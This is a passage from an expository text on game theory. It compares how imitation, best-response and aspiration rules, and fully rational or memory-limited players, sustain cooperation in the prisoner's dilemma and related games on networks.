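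When r = 0.05, a player defects only if all eight neighbours cooperate. By the same argument, at least 11% of players defect, compared with 5% in a well-mixed population. The grid therefore raises cooperation when r is high and lowers it when r is low. The two effects cancel when averaged over all the snowdrift games that Roca and colleagues tried.

Unconditional imitation gives a third prediction. In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli reported that a grid increases cooperation in games equivalent to the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues point out that both this study and Nowak and May's used unconditional imitation, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule. Under a single rule, results change smoothly from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game.

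Timing can also determine whether a network raises or lowers cooperation. EvoLudo describes simulations in which each player cooperates with its own probability, rather than always or never. When all players revised their strategies at the same time, those on a grid cooperated about 10% of the time, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. When they revised one at a time, the grid increased cooperation. The finding that timing makes little difference under the replicator rule therefore holds for players who always take the same action, but not necessarily for others.

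### Imitators who settle on bad outcomes

In the cases so far, the more demanding rule has removed the cooperation that imitation produced, but in the best-shot game it produces cooperation that imitation does not. Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary Network Games*, compared proportional imitation with best response in this game, using an approximation in which each neighbour contributes with the same probability.

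In the book example, a buyer earns 6, while its neighbours who don't buy earn 10 because they can borrow its book. Agents who copy higher-earning neighbours therefore never switch to buying, and buyers copy neighbours who don't buy until nobody has a book. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because anyone could gain 6 by buying. But imitators cannot discover this, because no buyer is left to copy.

Adding random mistakes to the imitation rule doesn't lead players to an equilibrium. If players sometimes copy a neighbour who did worse, the outcome stays the same as long as the probability of doing so is below 4/10, the cost of a book divided by its value. Above that, everyone ends up buying, which is not an equilibrium either.

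Best responders do reach a Nash equilibrium. A player buys only if none of its neighbours does. On a large random network with an average of k neighbours, this happens with a probability of about exp(−kρ), where ρ is the share of players who buy. The share is steady when

ρ = exp(−kρ)

If the average number of neighbours is four, about 30% of players buy. Best response therefore narrows the game's many equilibria to a definite prediction of how many players contribute, though not which ones.

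Cimini found that the rules differed much less in a coordination game, where the payoff from contributing rises as more neighbours contribute. Proportional imitation also reached Nash equilibria there. Copying neighbours works reasonably well when it is best to match them, but poorly when it is best to differ.

If best responders who make no mistakes stop changing their actions, they are by definition at a Nash equilibrium. This is why the rule produces contributions in the best-shot game and universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

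Best responders can also fail to cooperate when they have a safe alternative. In the game that Takesue studies, players can cooperate on a shared job, defect, or get the same benefit by going alone. With the payoffs given earlier (a benefit of 2.6 and a cost of 1.8 for going alone), cooperators, defectors and players who go alone all survived in simulations of 10,000 players on a grid. If going alone costs 1.7 instead, a player with one cooperating neighbour earns 3.6 by going alone and 3.4 by cooperating, and everyone ends up going alone.

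Takesue argues that cooperation must be the best choice for a player with just one cooperating neighbour, since otherwise an isolated pair of cooperators would not last. This gives two approximate conditions:

| Number of neighbours | Benefit must be above | Cost of going alone must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.875 |

With fewer neighbours, cooperation can survive even when the cost of going alone is fairly low, but the job has to be worth more. These conditions matched the simulations well, except that with four neighbours and a benefit above 3, cooperation could survive at lower costs of going alone than predicted. In an earlier study of the same game, placing imitators on a network let cooperation survive for a wider range of payoffs. Among best responders, by contrast, having only a few neighbours often made cooperation harder.

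### Imitators who see fewer payoffs

The rules above assume that a player sees either one neighbour's payoff or everyone's. Wang and colleagues studied the cases in between, with players who see s randomly chosen neighbours and put a weight θ on their own result. They assumed weak selection and gave everyone the same number of neighbours. In a large population, their condition for selection to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma simplifies to

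b/c > k + (2θ/(1 − θ)) × s(k − 1)/(s − 1)

as long as players see at least two neighbours. If they ignore their own payoff, θ is 0 and the condition is again b/c > k. The table gives the thresholds for players with four neighbours.

| Neighbours seen | Threshold if players ignore their own payoff | Threshold if a player's own payoff counts as much as each neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoffs have no effect | Never favours cooperation |
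| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

Seeing two neighbours supports cooperation as well as seeing all four only if players ignore their own payoffs. A player who compares itself with a neighbour is linked to its rival, as under birth-death updating, so a defector benefits from the cooperator it competes with. Seeing more neighbours partly offsets this by adding comparisons between neighbours, who are usually not linked to each other. When players put nearly all the weight on their own payoffs, the outcome is close to that of a well-mixed population, where selection never favours cooperation.

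This makes the rule b/c > k robust to how many neighbours people consult, but sensitive to whether they consider their own success. Cooperation does best under the assumption that people ignore their own success when deciding whether to change, which is one of the least plausible assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also studied group games. On networks with little clustering, the result reversed, and cooperation did better when players relied more on their own payoff and saw fewer neighbours.

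Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, looked at how people who belong to several groups choose whom to copy. In their model, a player picks s of its groups, looks at q members of each, and copies one of them, with better earners more likely to be chosen. The player ignores its own payoff. They proved that, under weak selection, the rule affects cooperation only through a quantity they call information diversity, the probability that two of the people consulted come from different groups:

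(sq − q)/(sq − 1)

Consulting two people in each of four groups and consulting three people in each of five groups both give 6/7, so the two rules have the same effect on cooperation.

In one of their games, a public goods game, each group multiplies its members' contributions by some factor and shares the result equally. Suppose everyone belongs to three groups of four. Contributing raises a player's own payoff only if the multiplier is above 4. Selection favours contributing at a multiplier above 2.8 if players consult one person from each group, and above 3 if they consult everyone in all three groups. If they consult people from only one group, the threshold is 4, so the network doesn't help. Consulting fewer people can therefore be better for cooperation, if they come from different groups.

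Lin and colleagues proved that higher information diversity makes cooperation easier in every group dilemma that fits their definition, if all groups are the same size and everyone belongs to the same number of them. In their simulations, higher diversity also made cooperation easier on less regular networks, including some built from real data. When each group has only two members, their condition for cooperation becomes b/c > k for players who consult at least two neighbours, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result.

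### Rules that ignore other people's payoffs

Aspiration rules, under which players compare their payoff with a target, give predictions that do not depend on the network. Zhou and colleagues proved this for weak selection, for networks of any shape and with links of any strength. The result holds even if players have different targets and respond to them differently, as long as each player's target is the same whichever action it takes.

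The proof relies on players switching almost independently of each other when payoffs hardly matter. On average, about half of each player's neighbours therefore cooperate, wherever the player is on the network. The more common action is the one that earns a higher payoff against an even mix of neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns b/2 − c per neighbour against this mix and a defector earns b/2, so defection is more common on every network, however large b is. Because selection is weak, only slightly more than half of the players defect.

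In a stag hunt, cooperation is more common if 1 + S is greater than T, or equivalently if x* is below one half. Best responders who start out evenly divided also end up cooperating under this condition. Two rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs therefore lead to cooperation in the same stag hunts, whatever the network.

To compare aspiration rules with imitation, Zhou and colleagues calculated thresholds for all 112 connected networks of six players. Letting players respond to payoffs in different ways changed the thresholds under imitation but not under aspiration rules. The exception for aspiration rules is when a player's target depends on their action. If players expect more when they defect, defectors are harder to satisfy and more likely to switch, so cooperation can become more common than defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

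## What fully rational players can sustain in repeated play

Myopic best responders always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but fully rational players who expect to meet again may cooperate. They do so because defecting today would lose them other players' cooperation later, not because successful cooperators form clusters.

### Retaliation between two players

Suppose Ann and Bea play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

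Each player has a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that she puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², and so on, so earning x in every round is worth x/(1 − δ) in total. The arithmetic is the same if players care equally about every round but the game continues after each one with probability δ.

Under a strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If Ann and Bea both follow it, each earns b − c per round. If Ann defects, she earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good for her when

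(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

which rearranges to

δ ≥ c/b

The threat is credible, because once Bea defects in every round, Ann's best response is to defect too. If δ is below c/b, no other threat works either, because a player who always defects never earns less than 0, which makes permanent defection the harshest punishment available.

The condition is the same on a network where everyone has k neighbours and treats them all alike. With b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours, a player earns 8 per round while everyone cooperates. Defecting earns 12 once and then 0. Both payoffs are proportional to k, so k cancels out and the threshold is ⅓ for any number of neighbours. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that population size doesn't affect the required patience either, provided that everyone can see what everyone else does.

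### The same game with imitators and with rational players

With b/c = 3 and four neighbours, the condition b/c > k fails, so selection favours defection among imitators who follow death-birth updating. Rational players with δ = 0.5 can cooperate in the same game, because cooperating forever is worth 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 and defecting is worth 12. Universal defection is also an equilibrium for every δ, because nobody gains by cooperating if they expect the others to defect whatever happens.

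| b/c | Neighbours | δ | Imitators (death-birth, weak selection) | Rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | Selection favours defection | Can all cooperate or all defect |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | Selection favours cooperation | Can all cooperate or all defect |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 | Selection favours cooperation | All defect |

Halving the number of neighbours, k, reverses the prediction for imitators but doesn't change the one for rational players, whose condition doesn't contain k. In the last row, imitators do better than rational players, who care too little about the future for retaliation to deter them. This doesn't affect the imitators, whose condition doesn't contain δ.

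### When players see only their neighbours

The calculation for rational players so far assumes that someone will carry out the punishment. On a network with local monitoring, where each player observes only its neighbours' actions, punishing may not be in anyone's interest.

The problem doesn't arise if players can choose a separate action for each neighbour. Each link is then a separate two-player game, and Ann can punish Bea without affecting anyone else. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) therefore focuses on games where a player must choose the same action for all its neighbours.

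Suppose Gil has four neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone follows grim trigger. One neighbour, Jo, defects. The other three have no link to Jo and don't know she defected. If Gil punishes her by defecting, he earns 9 this round from the other three, who then see him defect and stop cooperating, so he earns nothing afterwards. If he ignores her and keeps cooperating, he earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 in every round, worth 5/(1 − δ). Ignoring her is better if δ is above 4/9.

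On a network without loops, grim trigger therefore works only if δ is between ⅓ and 4/9, because less patient players would defect anyway and more patient ones wouldn't punish. With δ = 0.5, Gil is too patient to carry out the threat. If all players could see every move, he would have no reason to keep cooperating, because his other neighbours would already be defecting in response to Jo's defection.

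Glenn Ellison solved a similar problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. Suppose all players see the same random draw after each round, and with 20% probability it triggers a pardon, after which they ignore past play and start cooperating again. A player's current action can affect the next round only if there is no pardon, so the next round has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when the player weighs that effect, which lies between ⅓ and 4/9. Until the next pardon, cooperating yields 8/0.6 = 13.3 and defecting yields 12, so nobody defects first. If Jo defects anyway, Gil gets 9 from punishing her and 8.3 from ignoring her, so he punishes her. Rational players with δ = 0.5 can therefore cooperate on this network even though they see only their neighbours.

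Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains that Ellison then showed that sufficiently patient players can do without the shared draw. One way is to split the rounds into separate games. If δ = 0.9, players can treat rounds 1, 9, 17 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 10, 18 and so on as another, and retaliate only within the game where someone defected. The next round of the same game is then always eight rounds away and has a weight of 0.9⁸ = 0.43, which is again in the right range.

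Under grim trigger, a single mistake can also end cooperation everywhere. If Jo defects by accident, her neighbours defect, then their neighbours do, and nobody ever cooperates again. Shortening the punishment may not fix this, because neighbours may disagree about when it ends. Gil might have finished punishing Jo while Hana, who noticed a defection later, is just starting to punish Gil. According to Nava, researchers first solved this problem for players in a line, and then for all networks without loops by letting neighbours talk to each other. In 2011, Myeonghwan Cho used a shared random draw to solve it for any network.

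Loops make this harder because a wave of defections can reach Gil from one side and later from the other. Whether he should retaliate now depends on when he expects the second wave, which depends on parts of the network he can't see. Nava and Piccione, in *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring*, showed that patient players can cooperate even if they know only who their own neighbours are. In their equilibria, a player who sees an unexpected defection blames it on the neighbour who defected, doesn't expect further waves, and punishes for a limited time. These strategies work whatever the players believe about the rest of the network, provided they rule nothing out.

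### Punishment by people who were not harmed

Cooperation is harder to explain among people who rarely meet the same partner twice, since the victim of a defection may never get a chance to retaliate. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies how a whole community can punish a defector. In each round, everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen stranger. Players follow a version of grim trigger in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody. Defection then spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

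The number of defectors doubles in each early round, because almost every defector meets someone who is still cooperating. Defection reaches half of a population of 1,000 in about 10 rounds, and half of a population of a million in about 20. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first defector earns more than he would have by cooperating until about a third of the people he meets are defecting. On a rough calculation, the threat deters a player from defecting first if δ is at least 0.89 in the smaller population and 0.945 in the larger one, compared with ⅓ for two people who always play each other.

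A thousandfold increase in population therefore requires only somewhat more patience. Wolitzky calls the general condition, that (1 − δ) log N be small, "quite permissive". But the calculation covers only the decision to start defecting. As with Gil, a patient player who meets a defector may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Ellison invented his milder punishments for this setting, and they make cooperation possible for all the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the model.

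Wolitzky's more basic objection is that a large population will probably contain a few people who don't behave rationally. One person who always defects is enough to set off the infection, so everyone else soon stops cooperating too. Wolitzky argues that communities with such members must punish particular people, which requires much more information about who did what.

Kandori's paper also considers a community where everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with their behaviour. Sufficiently patient players can then achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Online marketplaces work similarly, since a seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating that future buyers can see. These systems depend on honest reports. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often responded to bad ratings by giving the buyer one in return, and in 2008 eBay stopped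 letting sellers rate buyers negatively.

### Folk theorems on networks

Folk theorems describe what patient players can achieve in repeated games in general. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 0. Under the standard folk theorem, roughly, if every player observes all past actions and δ is close enough to 1, every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff is the result of some equilibrium.

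On a network, the players needed to punish an offence may not have seen it. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies games where anyone's action can affect anyone else's payoff, but each player sees only its neighbours' actions and can send free messages only to them. Benso proves that the folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, which means that removing any one player leaves the others connected. A ring is 2-connected, but a row or a star is not.

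Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal stand in a row and share a lake that any of them can pollute. If Ann pollutes it, only Bea sees. Cal can't check what Bea tells him, and she could keep quiet or accuse Ann falsely. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala proved in 1998 that the folk theorem can fail on such networks. On a ring, Cal would also hear from the other direction.

In Benso's equilibrium, players follow the agreed plan. After a deviation, they pass on the deviator's name, then hold the deviator to its minmax payoff for a while, and finally reward the punishers, because punishing can lower their own payoffs.

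Most of the proof is about making the messages reliable. Every message includes a new random number between 0 and 1, which only the sender's neighbours receive directly. If a player lies, a neighbour who knows the message is false sends the liar's number around the cycle in the other direction. A player further away who receives the same number from both sides can tell that the message was false, because only players who heard from the liar directly could have known the number.

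If the longest cycle has m players, the procedure allows up to 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) rounds for the news to reach everyone, which is 120 rounds for a ring of 10 players and 19,110 for a ring of 100. With δ = 0.99, a punishment 120 rounds away has about 30% of the weight of one today, and a punishment 19,110 rounds away has essentially none. The theorem guarantees that some δ below 1 is high enough, but on a large network that δ may require much more patience than anyone really has. Benso also assumes that at most one player deviates or lies in any round, and that everyone knows the whole network.

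The "only if" part of the theorem means that on any network that isn't 2-connected, the folk theorem fails for some game, though not for every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector harms only its neighbours and they see the defection, patient players arranged in a line can cooperate without sending any messages.

Earlier theorems allowed other kinds of communication. In 1996, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman studied players who could make public announcements, and found that they can sustain cooperation if at least two others observe each player. With two witnesses, a false accusation or denial leads to contradictory announcements, which the group can punish.

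Nava observes that these theorems don't help much in identifying the best networks for cooperation, because almost any network will do if players are patient enough. The choice of network matters when δ is fixed. In a 2013 model by Wolitzky, adding links to an unchanging network never reduces the highest level of cooperation players can sustain, because news of a defection reaches more people sooner. S. Nageeb Ali and David Miller found in the same year that if the number of neighbours per player is capped, the best arrangement is separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Imitators who follow death-birth updating cooperate less easily when they have more neighbours, so a denser network can have opposite effects in the two kinds of model.

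Larger populations can still make cooperation harder for rational players to sustain if the available information doesn't grow with the population. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky compared how much players discount the future, 1 − δ, with the number of bits of information per player. If everyone learns only a noisy measurement of the lake's pollution level, one person among thousands has almost no effect on it. Unless players are extremely patient, they then behave nearly as they would in a one-shot game. This matters less on a network where neighbours watch each other, because each new player comes with new observers.

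### Exchanging favours

People who help each other usually do so one favour at a time, and they can end one relationship while keeping the others. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies cases where any two people need each other's help too rarely to cooperate if that were their only reason to, but the risk of losing several relationships at once can keep them cooperating. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (Gallo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified version of this model.

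In each round, there is a probability p that a given player needs a favour from a given neighbour. The favour is worth v to the person who receives it and costs the other person c. Anyone who refuses loses that link permanently. A link gives each person p(v − c) per round on average, so its total value is

L = p(v − c)/(1 − δ)

Suppose Ann and Cal are linked only to each other, with p = 0.1, δ = 0.9, v = 7 and c = 4. The link is then worth L = 0.1 × 3/0.1 = 3 to each of them. When Cal asks Ann for a favour, she can give up 4 to keep the link or refuse and lose it. She refuses, and so would Cal in her place.

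Now suppose that Ann, Bea and Cal are all linked to each other. If Ann refuses Cal, she and Cal each have one link left, to Bea. That link is worth 3 and a favour costs 4, so they will refuse Bea when she next asks, and she will refuse them. Refusing Cal therefore costs Ann two links, worth 6, and saves her only 4. She does the favour. (Counting only from the next round, the links are worth 2.7 each, which doesn't change any of these decisions.)

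Nobody in the triangle has to choose to punish Ann. Bea might like to keep exchanging favours with her after the quarrel with Cal, but can't rely on her, because Ann no longer has enough to lose. The same reasoning rules out cooperation on any network without loops when one link is worth less than a favour. Such a network always has someone with a single link, who will refuse to do favours, and once that link is lost, someone else has only one.

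Any ring can sustain favours with these numbers, but if one person in a ring of ten refuses by mistake, all ten links eventually disappear. Jackson and colleagues therefore look for networks where the damage stays among the person who refused and their neighbours. With these numbers, those networks are made of triangles that may share a player but form no cycle of more than three links. If Ann, Bea and Cal form one triangle and Ann, Dan and Eve another, a refusal between Ann and Bea ends the first triangle and leaves the second intact. Jackson and colleagues call such networks social quilts. Every link in one is "supported", meaning that the two people have a friend in common.

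The patches of the quilt have to be larger when links are worth less. If people need favours half as often, with p = 0.05, a link is worth 1.5. Two links are then worth 3, which is less than the 4 a favour costs, but three links are worth 4.5, so the smallest group that can exchange favours is now four people who are all linked to each other.

The network can also carry news of bad behaviour. In the triangle, Cal and Bea both know when Ann has lost a link, because the model assumes that everyone sees the whole network. *Cooperative networks with robust private monitoring* considers players who can cheat one neighbour without the others noticing. If all of a player's neighbours can see how it treats each of them, the same networks can sustain cooperation as when everyone sees everything. If they can't, the network has to spread information as well as give players enough to lose.

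A study in Peru suggests that relationships work as security for loans. Dean Karlan and co-authors surveyed two shantytown communities in Lima about who spent time together and who borrowed money from whom. In their model, which Wolitzky describes, a friend can vouch for a borrower, and if the borrower doesn't repay, the friendships connecting them to the lender are lost. Suppose Ann is connected to Cal only through Bea, and Ann's friendship with Bea is worth 50 while Bea's with Cal is worth 30. Cal will then lend Ann no more than 30. The survey data fitted this prediction, since how much a chain of friends mattered for borrowing depended largely on its weakest friendship. However, the model assumes that a broken promise ends a friendship and doesn't derive this from the friends' incentives.

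### What cooperation depends on in each model

| | Imitation (death-birth, weak selection) | Rational players in a repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and cost | b/c must be greater than k | c/b must be no greater than δ |
| Patience | No effect | Essential |
| Number of neighbours | More neighbours make cooperation harder | No effect on simple retaliation, and extra links can help by spreading news |
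| Cycles | The derivation of b/c > k assumes there are none | Needed to check reports, or when one link is worth less than a favour |
| What players observe | Neighbours' actions and payoffs | Neighbours' actions, and sometimes messages |

Rational players cooperate only while they expect others to punish defection. Imitators never look ahead, so their cooperation would often be a mistake for a rational player.

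### Too many equilibria again

This way of explaining cooperation predicts very little. A grid of 100 players with four neighbours each, whose opposite edges are joined so that nobody is on a border, has 200 links. If players can treat each neighbour differently and δ is at least c/b, cooperation on any set of links and defection on all the others is an equilibrium. There are 2²⁰⁰ such sets, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

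Even a single link has many equilibria. With b/c = 3 and δ = 0.9, Ann and Bea can agree to cooperate in every round, every second round, or every nth round for any n up to 10, and to defect forever if either breaks the agreement. (At n = 10, the next cooperative round has a weight of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, just above the required c/b = ⅓.) Their average payoff per round is then 2/n, which ranges from 2 down to 0.2, or 0 if they always defect.

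Game theorists can rule out some equilibria by adding requirements. Jackson and colleagues consider only networks that would survive renegotiation, but Gallo and colleagues, who tested the model in a laboratory experiment, say the remaining set is still too large to predict much. Wolitzky (2013) instead studies only the most cooperative equilibrium. This gives clear results about how the network affects the maximum possible cooperation, but players who cooperate less, or not at all, may be just as rational.

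Rubinstein's point that the theory doesn't explain how players know which equilibrium to expect applies here too. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis called this the problem of the "missing choreographer". Wolitzky suspects the problem might be worse in larger groups, and writes that he knows of no work on the question for repeated games. Evolutionary models avoid it by specifying how players change their behaviour and which few strategies they can use, so they usually predict which behaviour will spread. A folk theorem is more general because it allows every possible strategy, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular group of patient, rational neighbours will cooperate.

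## Optimising players with limited memory, computation or foresight

Some models lie between imitation, where players follow a fixed rule, and folk theorems, where players can remember every past move and compare every possible plan. Players in these models still choose the best strategy open to them, but they have little memory, lose some payoff by computing, or look only a few rounds ahead. When they cooperate, they do so because cooperating is their best choice given these limits.

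### Why a known last round ends cooperation

As the previous section explained, cooperation unravels backward from the last round if Ann and Bea know which round that will be. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1, and care equally about every round. Each then earns 0 in total, whereas constant cooperation would have earned each of them 200.

The gain that starts this unravelling is small. If Bea plays tit for tat, Ann earns 200 by cooperating throughout and 201 by defecting only in the last round. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) mentions Roy Radner's result that players who settle for almost the best reply can come close to full cooperation. In models of limited memory, players still try to earn the extra point, but their limited memory may prevent them from doing so.

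### Players who cannot count the rounds

These models usually represent a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, each of which specifies an action. Its state after each round depends only on its current state and what the other player did. The states are its only memory, so their number measures how complex the strategy is.

| Strategy | States needed |
|---|---|
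| Always defect | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 |
| Punish a defection for three rounds, then forgive | 4 |

Cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting takes 100 states. While Bea cooperates, Ann's automaton gets the same input every round, so if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same moves in a loop. With only 99 states, it must return to an earlier state by round 100, so its move in that round is one it has already made. If Ann wants to defect in the last round, she must also defect earlier, and Bea's tit for tat then retaliates. Ann earns at most 199 that way, so she does better to cooperate throughout.

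If both players are automata with 2 to 99 states, it is an equilibrium for both to play tit for tat and cooperate in all 100 rounds. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides on a 1994 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, considers automata of this size. The memory limit helps cooperation here because it rules out the plan that starts the unravelling, which is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Each player would still like to defect in the last round, but can't tell when it has come.

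### Why larger automata can also cooperate

A limit of 99 states is very tight, because counting to 100 takes only seven binary digits. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that cooperation does not depend on such a tight limit. As Neyman restates it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the theorem applies to automata with between N^(1/k) and N^k states in a game of N rounds, for any positive whole number k. If the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of what full cooperation would give.

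With k = 3, a game of 1,000 rounds would allow a billion states, far more than a player needs to count the rounds. In equilibrium, something else therefore has to fill the players' memory. Halpern and Pass (2014) explain in *Algorithmic Rationality* that the players make random moves for a short time and then have to remember them.

Suppose, for example, that each automaton has 10,000 states and the game lasts 100 rounds. If the first seven moves are random, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences. Bea will punish Ann if Ann can't repeat the sequence when their agreement calls for it. To remember the sequence and also know when round 100 arrives, Ann would need a separate state for each combination of a sequence and one of the 93 remaining rounds. That is 11,904 states, more than she has, so she gives up counting rounds. The seven random rounds lower the players' total payoffs only slightly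 in a game of 100.

This method works as long as the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. An automaton with exponentially many states can store a random sequence as long as the game and still count the rounds. Neyman shows that the equilibria are then the same as in the unrestricted game, so the players always defect. Only one of the two players needs to have limited memory for the method to work, according to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*.

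The theorem is a much less convincing explanation of why people cooperate than the tit-for-tat example. Halpern and Pass object that the strategies are too complex. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that any noise will make a pattern designed to exhaust a player's memory collapse, since one misremembered move looks like a breach of the agreement. The theorem also brings back the problem of too many equilibria. In a long game, average payoffs in equilibrium can come close to any achievable combination that gives neither player less than 0, and always defecting remains an equilibrium.

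### When players drop the threats they never use

Limited memory can also prevent cooperation. In Rubinstein's 1986 model, the game never ends and an automaton may have any number of states, but each state takes a little effort to maintain. The players care first about their average payoff. Between two automata that earn the same, players prefer the one with fewer states.

If Ann and Bea both use grim trigger, they always cooperate, so neither ever enters the state that punishes defection. Ann can save a state by dropping it, and her average payoff stays the same. But her automaton then always cooperates, so Bea does better by defecting. Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein proved that the two players can't sustain full cooperation in any solution of his model, and he compared the result to social institutions that decay when people don't use them regularly.

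Threats survive only if the players also use the punishing states in ordinary play. Suppose Ann defects while Bea cooperates in one round, and they swap roles in the next. Ann's automaton leaves its defecting state only after Bea has cooperated, so if Bea refuses to cooperate when it is her turn, Ann keeps defecting. Ann can't drop this state, because she needs it for her own turn to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gains 3 in one round and loses 1 in the next, for an average of 1 per round, half of what they would earn by always cooperating. Apart from constant defection, all of Rubinstein's solutions give the players payoffs that they could get by taking turns like this, though one of them may get to defect more often than the other.

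A limit on memory and a preference for using less memory therefore have opposite effects on cooperation in these models. In a game of known length, players with too few states cannot count the rounds, so they cannot time a defection for the end. In an endless game there is no last round to count towards, and players who want to save states drop the threats that sustain cooperation.

Rubinstein's result is sensitive to his assumptions, and he called his measure of complexity "fairly naive". Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that the folk theorem holds if using more memory lowers a player's payoff, instead of serving only to break ties, and players can choose their automata at random. Full cooperation is then possible, along with every other outcome the folk theorem allows.

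### When keeping count costs more than it gains

Halpern and Pass let players use any computer program as a strategy and subtract the cost of running it from their payoff. In their example, you see a large odd number and win $2 if you correctly say whether it is prime, but lose $1,000 if you are wrong. You can also decline to answer and take $1. A player with free computation always works out the answer, but if computation is costly, a sensible player takes the dollar once the number is long enough.

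They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma of known length N, in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn −3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns −5. (These are the payoffs for b = 8 and c = 2, with 3 subtracted from each.) Each player sees the other's last move before choosing, so tit for tat needs no memory. A program that keeps track of the round number needs memory, and using it lowers the player's payoff by at least α.

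If Bea plays tit for tat, Ann's best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns her 2 more in round N, worth 2δᴺ at the start of the game. Keeping count is not worth the trouble if

α ≥ 2δᴺ

With δ = 0.9, a player gains about 0.7 by defecting in the final round of a 10-round game and 0.01 in a 50-round game. In the longer game, full cooperation gives each player about 27, so even a very small penalty for using memory is enough to prevent the final defection.

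Ann could also defect without counting, but then she can't time her defection for the last round. If she defects in an earlier round, she gains 2 and loses at least 6 in the next. She could defect at random, but Halpern and Pass show that this doesn't raise her payoff if δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds. Tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium. If memory lowers only Ann's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which she plays tit for tat, while Bea cooperates until the last round and then defects.

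As with a small automaton, the limit helps cooperation by making it not worthwhile to keep track of when the game ends. The strategy is simple, and the penalty for using memory can be small. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by repeating the experiment with a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If players behave differently when they can see the counter, remembering the round number probably takes them some effort. They note that competitive swimmers use counters to see how many laps remain.

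The main weakness is that, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, a modeller can make any computable strategy optimal by assigning a high enough cost to every alternative. The explanation is therefore only as good as the evidence for the particular cost. Costs can also leave a game with no equilibrium. If randomising in rock-paper-scissors has an extra cost, each player prefers some fixed choice to randomising, but no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

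The players in this model also remain highly rational in one respect, because running a program reduces their payoff but finding the best one does not. Rubinstein likewise left out the effort of working out which rule is best. A player too limited to count to 100 may also be too limited to compare every possible strategy.

### What changes on a network

All these results on memory and computation concern two players. Neyman's theorems for games of known length cover only two players, and his results for three or more players in endless games are partial. One reason is that the harshest punishment a group can inflict on one of its members may depend on whose automata are larger. This difficulty doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where permanent defection is always the harshest punishment.

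A more serious objection for networks is that the automata in the two-player models can't tell opponents apart. Rubinstein's automaton reads a single move each round, so if Gil gave it all his neighbours' moves one after another, it would react the same way to a defection by Hana as to one by Jo. Neyman's more general definition avoids this by letting the next state depend on what every other player did, but the number of states then grows quickly.

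| Strategy toward each neighbour | States with 1 neighbour | With 4 neighbours | With 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Punish for three rounds, then forgive | 4 | 256 | 1,048,576 |

Gil could instead run a separate automaton for each neighbour, which takes only 8 states in total for tit for tat with four neighbours. The two-player results then apply to each link, but only because Gil is playing four unrelated games and the network no longer matters.

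The number of neighbours also matters when counting is costly, because Gil needs only one count for all his links but gains c from each of them in the last round. With k neighbours, the cost of memory must therefore be at least k × cδᴺ to deter him. For the payoffs that Halpern and Pass use, with δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the required cost rises from about 0.01 with one neighbour to 0.04 with four. More neighbours make cooperation harder to sustain, although the effect is small in long games.

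If Gil must treat all his neighbours alike, it isn't clear what tit for tat means when only Jo defects. Punishing Jo also punishes the others, as it did with fully rational players, and none of the two-player theorems covers this problem.

### Looking a few rounds ahead

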